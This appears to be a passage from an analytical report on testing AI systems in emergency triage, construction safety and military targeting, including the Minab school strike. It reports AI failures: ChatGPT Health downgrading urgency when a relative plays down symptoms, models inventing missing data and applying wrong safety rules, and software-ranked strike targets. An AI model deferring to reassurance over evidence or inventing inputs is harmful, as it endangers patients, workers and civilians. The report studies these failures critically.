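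The equal numbers of patients at each level also affect the overall accuracy. In the original database, level 3 is by far the most common. With that mix, and the same accuracy at each level, GPT-5.2's overall accuracy from the record alone would be about 57% instead of 41.8%. It would be no safer, because it would still give the right level to fewer than one in ten level 1 patients.

An older type of model did better on the same records. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, was trained on 800 of the patients and gave the right level for 54.5% of the other 200. It had the advantage of training on worked examples from the same hospital, which GPT-5.2 didn't have, but a department with past records could train a random forest too. A language model isn't necessarily the best tool when the input is a short list of measurements.

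### The ChatGPT Health test and its critics

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026, according to NDTV. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York published an independent test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

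Researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 vignettes, or short written descriptions of patients, each presented under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was. You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* lists the model's four options: staying at home, a routine appointment within a few weeks, an urgent appointment within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency room immediately. The model under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies.

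ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But its advice on borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the vignette played down the symptoms. In one case, according to DHInsights, it correctly described the signs of early respiratory failure but still advised the patient to wait.

The 51.6% and the 14% missed by the Swiss dispatchers are both shares of all emergencies, but they don't show that the model is almost four times worse. The Swiss cases were ordinary ambulance missions, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues designed their vignettes as a stress test. The physicians only set the reference standard, so we don't know how nurses or dispatchers would have done on the same vignettes. Each vignette also appeared 16 times, so a single difficult case could produce as many as 16 errors,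 which makes the 960 responses much weaker evidence than 960 different patients would be.

The most direct criticism of the test is that its format caused the failures, as Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) conclude in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The test forced the model to answer A, B, C or D, restricted its use of its own knowledge and kept it from asking the patient questions. People who consult a chatbot about chest pain don't impose such rules. The three researchers ran 17 scenarios on five general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 1,275 trials with the exam format and 850 with messages of the kind a patient might write.

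This is a serious objection to using 51.6% as an estimate for ordinary users. But it doesn't establish a lower figure for ChatGPT Health, because the replication covered only part of the original test and used other models. A user who reads an accurate description of respiratory failure followed by advice to wait might still wait.

The exam format may be more realistic for dispatch software, because a program that assigns a priority from one to five has to make a forced choice. If the model's free-text explanation of the danger is correct but it assigns priority four, the ambulance will still be late. A good result in free conversation therefore isn't enough, and a centre should test the exact output that its staff or software will act on.

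### Newer models on free-text questions

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial systems in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. The researchers wrote 50 vignettes in Chinese about conditions such as testicular torsion and urinary retention. Some included misleading details, such as a patient playing down the symptoms. Each model answered every vignette three times in free text, and two urologists classified the 900 answers as emergency care, a routine appointment or observation at home.

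The models chose the right level of care in 89.1% of answers. Four of the six recommended emergency care every time it was needed, while Kimi 3.0 did so 98.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 93.3% of the time. The models rarely sent non-emergency patients to hospital. Most mistakes were between a routine appointment and staying at home.

This is almost the opposite of the ChatGPT Health result. The newer models and the free-text format may both have helped, but the task was also easier. It covered a single specialty, many of its emergencies have striking symptoms, and there were only three triage levels. Cai and colleagues had no category between emergency care and a routine appointment, whereas in the ChatGPT Health test a model could under-triage an emergency by recommending an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Half of Cai and colleagues' vignettes were emergencies, so a system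 that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies.

The urologists judged 28 of the 900 answers (3.1%) to be dangerous, for example because they could delay care or lead patients to treat themselves unsafely. The models failed to recommend emergency care in only six of the answers where it was needed, so at least 22 of the dangerous answers were dangerous for some other reason. A test that recorded only the triage level could have missed them.

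The models also sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Depending on the model, all three answers to a vignette gave the same urgency level in 78% to 96% of cases. For three of the 25 emergencies, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended something less urgent than emergency care in at least one run. Testers therefore need to ask each question more than once.

No doctors or nurses took this test either. Four models missed none of the 25 emergencies, but 25 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of several per cent.

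### Why the type of test can change the ranking

Suppose a man collapses in cardiac arrest and makes a rasping noise. His wife calls for an ambulance and says he's snoring and she can't wake him. The same event could reach a model in four ways, each of which favors either the model or the human it is compared with.

In a vignette, the author might write "58-year-old man, unresponsive, gasping". The author has then already done the hard part, which is recognising that the snoring the wife describes is gasping. Models handle such descriptions well because medical textbooks are full of them. A dispatcher given the vignette can't hear the wife or ask her questions. Vignettes can still be difficult if the author adds misleading details or leaves out important ones, as the ChatGPT Health result suggests. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model was right in only 47.5% of 10,980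 answers about 61 scenarios, and another in which ChatGPT was right for 76.6% of actual patients.

A dispatcher writes her notes after she has already formed an opinion. If she recognised a cardiac arrest, she probably recorded it, and if she didn't, she might have written "unwell, asleep". A model that relies on those notes will repeat her judgement, whether it was right or wrong. Comparing the model's answer with her decision makes this worse, because she supplied both the evidence and the answer used to judge the model.

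A model tested on a recording gets the caller's actual words and the dispatcher's questions. It only has to detect cardiac arrest, whereas the dispatcher was also taking down an address and sending an ambulance, perhaps at the end of a long shift. This comparison favours the model if it will have to handle calls alone, but it is a reasonable test for software that will listen in while a dispatcher talks.

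On a live call, a dispatcher who is unsure about a patient's breathing can ask the caller to put the phone next to the patient's mouth. A model that only listens can't do that, and one that talks has to generate the request within seconds and word it so that a terrified person understands. Delays, bad lines and downtime also count as errors on a live call.

A simulated emergency call may look realistic but still differ considerably from a live one. In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language models play both the caller and the dispatcher in scenarios based on hospital records. Four physicians assessed 100 of these calls and found that the dispatcher model gave advice in 91% of them. The team presents the system as a way to study and refine call protocols, which is a sensible use. The study doesn't show how the model would handle real callers, because it used no recordings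 of them and a simulated wife may simply say that her husband is breathing abnormally, which a real caller might not put so clearly.

The Copenhagen classifier is unusual because it has been tested on both recordings and live calls. Its sensitivity was almost the same in both tests, but it raised a little over twice as many false alarms as the dispatchers on recordings and more than six times as many on live calls.

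## Hazard spotting, calculation and code checking in construction

In most tests of language models in construction, researchers give a model stored photographs or written problems and mark its answers. These tests are more like Copenhagen's study of recordings than its live trial. Researchers have tested models on spotting hazards in pictures, writing small safety programs, doing structural calculations and finding the regulations that apply.

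### General models and site photographs

In hazard spotting, a model receives a site photograph with a short instruction and returns a list of hazards. Construction researchers usually report recall (also called sensitivity), which is the share of real hazards that the model lists, and precision, which is the share of listed hazards that are real.

*Prompt to Protection* (Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 16 photographs of American building sites. A panel of 17 construction professionals had found 120 hazards in the photographs. The models got three levels of help.

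| Instruction | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A bare request to list all hazards | 29–38% | 25–42% |
| With a chart of ten hazard sources | 62–72% | 33–60% |
| With the chart and three worked examples | 69–86% | 50–59% |

With a bare request, the models missed roughly two thirds of the hazards. With worked examples, GPT-4.5 had the best recall but still missed one hazard in seven, and about four in ten of the hazards it listed weren't on the panel's list. The last row covers only 13 photographs because the other three served as the examples. Two of the five models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, came out in 2024, so their scores are out of date. The other three date from early 2025.

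The chart sorts hazards by their source of energy, such as gravity, pressure, sound or radiation. It probably led the models to list hazards that people rarely mention. In *How Reliable Are Large Language Models?*, by Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues, models given only a basic request did best on common hazards such as falls and moving objects, and worst on noise, weather, ergonomics, radiation and pressure. That paper seems to use the same photographs and repeats some of the same results, so it doesn't confirm them independently. Recall counts a missed noise hazard and a missed roof edge equally, so part of the improvement may be on hazards that rarely kill workers. A foreman who photographs a trench and simply asks whether it looks safe doesn't give the model the chart, so he may not get the same improvement.

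*Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models* (La Fata, Barone and Cammarata, 2026) tested whether a model could tell that a scene needed intervention at all. Four safety experts, each with 30 years' experience, rated 102 photographs, half from the web and half from building sites in Sicily. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave each photograph a danger score from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a photograph as hazardous if it scored 0.4 or more. By the experts' average scores, 92 photographs were hazardous, and GPT-4o missed 28 of them, for a sensitivity of 69.6%.

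One of the photographs GPT-4o missed showed workers without helmets or gloves within the operating area of a concrete pump. The experts gave it an average score of 0.69, while GPT-4o gave it 0.3 and mentioned the workers' high-visibility vests and the site's fencing.

In a rough comparison based on the published ratings, each expert missed two to five hazardous scenes when measured against the average of the other three, while the model missed 28. However, experts with similar backgrounds may overlook the same hazards, and this comparison would not count those.

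GPT-4o's result depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3 instead of 0.4, it would have missed only two of the 92 hazardous scenes, but it would also have flagged nine of the ten scenes that the experts considered acceptable. This is about as good as flagging every photograph.

Chaudhary and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ordinary workers missed about 40% of hazards. By that figure, workers do better than a model given a bare request and worse than most models given the chart. But the chart also helps people, so a fair comparison would give it to both. The human figure is also uncertain. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models?* describes the models' average recall of 30% as comparable to that of untrained people, which is hard to reconcile with workers finding 60% of hazards.

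### A detector that looks up similar photographs

In *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026) added retrieval to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. Their software compares a new photograph with 1,040 labelled ones and selects the five most similar. The model then receives the new photograph, the labels of those five and a checklist. It may report a hazard only if it finds at least one sign of unsafe behaviour, one of an unsafe physical condition, and one of a missing safeguard or poor supervision. If it confirms a hazard, the software looks up regulations and a language model writes a report.

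The team tested the system on 260 other photographs, which contained 421 labelled hazards.

| Stage | Precision | Recall | Reported hazards without visible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with a bare request | 0.451 | 0.658 | 55.0% |
| With similar photographs | 0.950 | 0.898 | 4.3% |
| With similar photographs and the checklist | 0.987 | 0.899 | 1.0% |
| Final written report | 0.939 | 0.896 | 6.1% |

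The paper's summary describes the third row by its precision, 0.987, and its F1 score, 0.941, and leaves out the recall. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Solving for recall gives

R = F1 × P / (2 × P − F1) = 0.941 × 0.987 / (1.974 − 0.941) ≈ 0.899

which matches the figure in the paper's full results. The system therefore missed about one hazard in ten, or roughly 43 of the 421. Someone who read only the precision might think it missed almost nothing.

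Most of the improvement came from the similar photographs, and changing the model made less difference. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, still reported hazards without visible support 44.9% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the complete system. Writing the final report also introduced errors. The table's figures imply that false claims rose from about 5 in the checklist to about 25 in the report.

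The system found 93.5% of the hazards in clear photographs but only 77.2% of those in blurred ones. Orooje and colleagues recommend that software send poor photographs to a person or request new ones, instead of treating them as free of hazards. When none of the five similar photographs showed the right kind of hazard, 26.3% of the system's claims lacked visible support, compared with 3.8% otherwise. The labelled collection contains only 13 electrocution hazards. The test set contains only five collapse hazards and one fire or explosion hazard, so the results are very weak evidence of how well the system detects either.

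The checklist could also lead the model to leave out an obvious danger. Suppose someone photographs an open roof edge at lunchtime, when no one is near it. Because the picture shows no unsafe behaviour, the model should not report the edge under the rule, even though an inspection should find it before anyone gets close. The people who labelled the test photographs used the same scheme, so the test may not count such omissions as errors. The model doesn't always follow the rule, however. In one sample output in the paper, it reports a fall hazard on a scaffold while stating that it observed no unsafe worker behaviour.

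The tests differ too much for a direct comparison between the one hazard in ten missed here and the 40% that workers reportedly miss. With a bare request, GPT-4V had a recall of 0.658 in this study, about twice that of the five models in *Prompt to Protection*. The photographs in this study averaged 1.6 hazards each, in ten broad categories such as "fall", while those in *Prompt to Protection* averaged 7.5.

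As with flagged emergency calls, a smaller share of alerts would be correct on a site where most photographs show no hazard. At the checklist stage, the system raised about two false alarms per 100 photographs. Suppose a contractor takes 2,000 photographs a day, containing 20 hazards. At the same rates, the system would find 18 of them and raise about 38 false alarms, so about a third of its alerts would be correct.

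A newer test set, *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), includes photographs without hazards and records the month and site of each picture, so testers can check whether a model performs as well at a different site or time of year. One of its tasks is multiple choice, which is easier than spotting a hazard without suggested answers.

### Programs that run but apply the wrong rule

Language models also let people without programming skills create safety calculators. A foreman describes what he needs, and the model writes a program that gives a load limit or a safe distance. Doing this without reading the code is called vibe coding.

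*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested three small models on 150 such requests, each written as if by a safety manager, a foreman or a worker. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so their results are of historical interest. The third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025.

| Model | Scripts that ran, out of 150 | Of those, scripts with wrong safety logic |
|---|---|---|
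| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 (35.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 80 (56.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 (41.4%) |
| All three | 384 of 450 | 174 (45.3%) |

A program stops with an error message when the computer can't carry out an instruction, such as dividing a number by a word. But if the program divides by 2 where the regulations require 4, it still runs and prints a wrong result. GPT-4o-mini's scripts ran without errors most often but also had the highest share of wrong logic.

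Scaffold loads provide a simple illustration. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires a scaffold to hold its own weight plus at least four times the maximum intended load. Uddin's grading guide gives a script with a factor of two as an example of a failure. Suppose a platform would collapse under 2,400 pounds beyond its own weight:

- The correct limit is 2,400 / 4 = 600 pounds.
- The faulty script's limit is 2,400 / 2 = 1,200 pounds.
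- Three bricklayers with tools, at 250 pounds each, and 300 pounds of bricks weigh 1,050 pounds.

The faulty script prints "SAFE", although the load is 75% over the legal limit. The scaffold would probably hold that day, which makes the mistake hard to notice. But if rot had halved the planks' strength, the platform would collapse at 1,200 pounds, and another 300 pounds of bricks would bring it down. Even the weakened platform could hold twice the correct limit.

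The 45.3% is only a rough estimate of how often such programs are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the requests and graded the scripts. Two software developers graded a sample of 90 and mostly agreed with its grades, but an expert in construction safety might have judged some of the rules differently. Some requests have no clear right answer, such as one for a "check-bot" to decide whether a fire extinguisher will work. Larger, newer models would probably do better.

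Uddin also reports that the models invented missing data in 65% of scripts for the safety manager and 87% for the worker. These figures are less useful because the test's instructions told the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing. Invented data can still be dangerous. In one request, a foreman asks whether a 15-foot trench needs a shield but doesn't mention the soil. If the model fills in firm clay, its script could approve trench walls that would collapse in loose sand.

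Uddin recommends that language models only interpret the request and pass the numbers to a calculator that experts have already checked. This prevents wrong formulas, but the model could still misread a 50-foot drop as 15 feet, so the tool should display its inputs before it gives an answer. A firm that uses a generated script anyway should test it on cases with known answers, such as the scaffold example, where 600 pounds should pass and 601 should fail.

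### Structural calculations

To calculate the forces in a building frame, an engineer first specifies in analysis software where the beams and columns meet, how the ground supports them, and what loads they carry. If any of these details is wrong, the software still calculates precise forces, but for a different structure.

A language model can write this description. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), the model takes a text that describes the frame and its loads and names the analysis program, and writes a script for that program. The 20 test frames have sideways forces at each floor and an even load along every beam. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) also uses 20 frames, including one derived from Notre-Dame de Paris and one from a pavilion of the Louvre.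 Researchers have since applied language models to three-dimensional frames in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026).

*A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy on 20 benchmark frames. According to the paper, realistic structures often take hundreds or thousands of steps to describe, and earlier systems of this kind could typically handle only a few. It also reports that its system works on larger buildings.

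Long descriptions are harder because a single wrong step can spoil the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, it would get a 100-step description entirely right about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step description only about 37%. Real errors aren't independent, since a script may repeat the same mistake on every floor, and some mistakes make the software stop. The calculation still shows why a system that scores well on small frames may not score well on a tower.

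A hypothetical beam shows how an error can get past a basic check. It spans 8 metres, carries 20 kilonewtons per metre and has ends that are free to rotate. The greatest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be, is 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres. If the script mistakenly prevents both ends from rotating, the software calculates 20 × 8² / 12, or about 107 kilonewton-metres. An engineer who relies on this result will choose a beam that has to resist 50% more bending than it was designed for.

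Engineers often check that the upward forces at the supports add up to the load. That check wouldn't reveal the mistake here, because the forces add up in both versions, at 80 kilonewtons per end. A one-line hand calculation of the moment would reveal it, if the engineer knows how the builders will connect the beam.

### Regulations and the final check

Code checking means comparing a design or site with the rules. The software has to find the right provision, apply its conditions and exceptions, and use the right measurements. Orooje and colleagues measured the first step for site-safety regulations. Their system selected three provisions for each hazard it had confirmed, and two safety professionals judged their relevance. The professionals rated 8.6% of the provisions irrelevant, and 1.7% came from the wrong jurisdiction. The remaining 91.4% include provisions that were only partly relevant.

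The most common failure, especially for electrical hazards, was citing a provision from the right field that didn't address the specific situation. Such a mistake can look convincing because the provision is real. An electrician who asks about working near a live cable might get a genuine rule for cables that are switched off. He could look up the rule, confirm that it exists and still get a fatal shock. A model that finds the right rule may also apply it incorrectly, as Uddin's scripts show.

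A model's accuracy on calculations or regulations also has to be compared with the errors that engineers make and the share that a checker catches:

errors remaining = errors made × (1 − share caught)

Suppose, as an illustration, that engineers make a serious error in 4 of 100 calculations and a checker catches 75% of them, leaving one. If a model makes 8 errors and the checker catches the same share, two remain. But if the checker asks the model to review its own work and it repeats most of its mistakes, the check might catch only 25%, leaving six. An independent calculation is therefore a better check than a second reading of the same output.

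In the United States, a licensed engineer normally has to seal a building's structural drawings and is responsible for them whatever software he used. This gives him a strong reason to check a model's work, though the seal doesn't show how carefully he checked it. None of the tests described here tracked a model's output to a working site, so they can't show whether a model's errors have injured or killed anyone.

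A foreman's homemade scaffold calculator may get no engineering review. OSHA requires a competent person to inspect scaffolds for visible defects before each shift. That person may find a rotten plank, but has little reason to open the app on the foreman's phone and check its calculations, such as whether it divides by two or by four.

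## Target selection and intelligence analysis in war

Armed forces rarely have known correct answers against which to check target selection, whereas a construction firm can test a scaffold calculator with a load whose legal limit it already knows. They may learn what was inside a building only after they have hit it, and they seldom publish what they learn. The fullest public record concerns the Maven Smart System and its use in the air war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

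### From sensor to strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to soldiers, at first by sorting drone footage. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the Maven Smart System as the platform that puts the programme's data feeds on a single map. At US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

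Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked in a valley:

1. An image-recognition model finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it. This model is a classifier.
2. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. Analysts compare the sighting with radar, intercepted signals and documents. A language model can answer their questions in plain English, work through files they upload and look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections.
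4. The launcher goes on a target list with a priority. Target specialists and lawyers review it, and a commander approves it.
5. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit the launcher, using limits such as time, distance and fuel. An officer chooses one and orders the strike.
6. Sensors film the result, and analysts assess the damage.

A fixed site, such as a headquarters, can skip the first two steps of this process because it may already be in an intelligence database. If its entry is wrong, even a perfect image-recognition model won't correct it unless someone runs the model on a new picture of the site and compares the result with the entry.

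### What officials have confirmed

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven combines radar, imagery and intercepted communications, then proposes which unit should strike and with what weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said the same month that AI tools help his staff go through huge amounts of data in seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports both statements. Neither official specified in these statements what a language model did.

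The claims about language models rest on weaker evidence. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and CSIS writes that Claude has powered Maven's language functions to date. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises two newspaper reports on the combined system. The Washington Post reported that it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, and the Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike. Both reports describe Maven and Claude as one system, so they don't establish which of the two produced a given coordinate or ranking.

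| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Maven helped identify targets and choose weapons in Iran | Named officials |
| Image recognition labels objects, and people can check the labels | Pentagon demonstrations |
| A language model can search documents and find patterns in detections | A named former Maven official and unpublished Palantir documents |
| Claude helped suggest or rank targets in Iran | Press reports |
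| Language models made targeting five times faster | One unnamed official |
| Centcom staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials involved in an internal investigation |

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that it remains unclear how closely people checked the software's work in Iran.

### Errors at 342 targets a day

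On 8 April the White House announced that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 342 a day. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the US credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. As a count of strikes, that figure fits only the first day, since 38 days at that rate would total 38,000.

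Nobody has published the true share of targets that were wrong, either for the software or for the people who approved its suggestions. But it is easy to calculate what a given rate would mean:

| Share of targets that were wrong | Wrong targets in 38 days | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | one every three days |
| 1% | 130 | 3 to 4 |
| 5% | 650 | 17 |
| 10% | 1,300 | 34 |

"Wrong" here means that the target was not a military one. The number of civilian deaths doesn't show how often targets were wrong, because one wrong strike can kill 150 people or nobody. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, according to Shoker and Dorsey, but some of those people may have died in strikes on real military sites.

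The pace also limits how long anyone can spend on a target. If each target gets 30 minutes of one officer's time, checking 342 targets a day takes 171 hours, or about 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, though planners could do much of that before the war began. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve an average day's list in under two hours.

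In Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that, according to media investigations, Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because analysts were under pressure to approve them quickly. Neither account attributes the list to a language model. No comparable review time is public for Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, but it does not give the length of the reviews that followed.

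### Where the 60% figure comes from

Because no error rate is available for Iran, some articles on the war use figures from a Bloomberg report of February 2024, two years before the war. Bloomberg reported that Maven recognised a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises the report's opening scene, from the summer of 2020. At an army base in North Carolina, software scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. *Project Maven how US AI system failed to change Ukrainian conflict* (2024), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the figures. The corps's soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time,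 while Maven's rate was "closer to 60%" and could fall to 30% "on a snowy day". The Brennan Center correctly dates the two Maven figures to 2024, but it also limits the 60% to good weather, a condition missing from the quoted wording.

These results are for image recognition, so they don't measure how often Claude misreads a document or ranks a target badly. They also concern tanks, whereas the White House's list for Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The models have probably changed since 2024.

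The meaning of "60% of the time" is also unclear. It could be sensitivity, meaning Maven missed 40 of every 100 real tanks, which would mostly be a problem for the army. Or it could be precision, meaning 40 of every 100 objects that Maven labelled as tanks were something else, such as lorries or farm machines. That would be far more dangerous for civilians, unless the analyst who checked the label noticed the error.

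Maven's accuracy also appears to vary too much between settings for a single rate to describe it. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers could train a new model for each setting, but each might need 10,000 labelled images.

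Image-recognition models can also be badly calibrated. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an older targeting algorithm that was right only 25% of the time while its confidence was 90%. An officer who used that score to decide which detections to recheck would have skipped most of the wrong ones.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. In March, Iranian officials said 168 children had been killed (Reuters, 2026).

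The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not published its findings, so the public account depends mostly on officials who spoke anonymously. They describe a chain of failures that started with old data:

- The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided the two by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.
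- In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting.
- The database therefore still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Centcom officers used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites.
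- The site went into Maven with other possible targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day.
- No one from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed it. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine.

Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) independently supports the first part of this account. It includes a satellite picture from December 2025 that shows the school walled off from the compound and people standing in front of it. Anyone who saw a picture like that before the strike would have had good reason to question the database entry.

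The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says the New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on a satellite picture about seven years old that didn't show the school. But a picture of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls had been built and painted. The picture may be older than reported, or the officials may have missed what it showed.

The officials also blame over-reliance on AI. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. It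 might still have missed this one, because software can't read a note in a system it isn't connected to. It would have needed a recent picture of the site and a reason to compare it with the entry.

None of this establishes that a language model helped cause the strike. Bloomberg's sources refer to the AI in Maven as a whole. A language model could have ranked the site, or summarised its file and left out a sign of doubt, but no public evidence shows that it did either. Maven's logs for this target would settle the question, provided they include any text the model wrote about it.

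Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed human error in wartime. In RUSI's analysis, the fault also appears to be human, though AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in the process. Both explanations are compatible with Bloomberg's later account, in which people left the wrong entry in the database and others assumed that software had checked it. Blaming only the database would miss that assumption, which could recur with a different entry.

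United Nations investigators reported in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, saying it had achieved nothing for human rights.

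By September the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to delay it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), relaying The Atlantic, still said that the causes of the strike had not been stated. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon could delay this by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished, and Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

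People made deadly targeting errors before Maven had its present role. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Minab shows how an old error can pass through a fast process without anyone catching it, but we can't conclude from it that AI has made deadly targeting errors more frequent, because there is no published error rate for human targeting either.

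### Speed and precision

The military's case for Maven begins with a shortage of analysts. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites alone. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Officers also had to move information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Stanley. If Maven frees this time, analysts could examine each target more thoroughly. A strike planned with current drone video should also be more precise than one planned with an old map.

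Fairly good evidence suggests that the system saves labour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied its use by the 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a famously efficient cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The passage CSIS quotes is about efficiency and doesn't compare how often the two cells chose the wrong target.

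Whether this makes strikes safer for civilians depends on how commanders use the saved time. They can check each target more carefully or attack more targets, and in Iran they clearly did the second. The expected number of wrong strikes is

wrong strikes = targets × share that are wrong

CSIS credits Maven with helping to raise tenfold the number of targets that US forces could strike in a day. If they struck ten times as many targets, the share that were wrong would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrong strikes the same. If that share fell by 50%, there would still be five times as many wrong strikes.

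Defenders of the system could reply that this leaves out the benefits, since a fast campaign may destroy missiles before anyone fires them and may end a war sooner. Those benefits could be large, but they depend on the course of the whole war and are much harder to measure than a wrong strike. Critics also have a problem with evidence. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Craig Jones, an expert on kill chains at Newcastle University, who argues that AI multiplies the degrees of error by orders of magnitude but doesn't cite a measurement.

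The Pentagon also says that AI can help protect civilians directly. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence reportedly built a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment, and an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim and that faster validation isn't necessarily more accurate. They consider the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested, which seems right. The Pentagon could strengthen the evidence by publishing how often the assistant missed a school or a clinic.

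### Who tests the system

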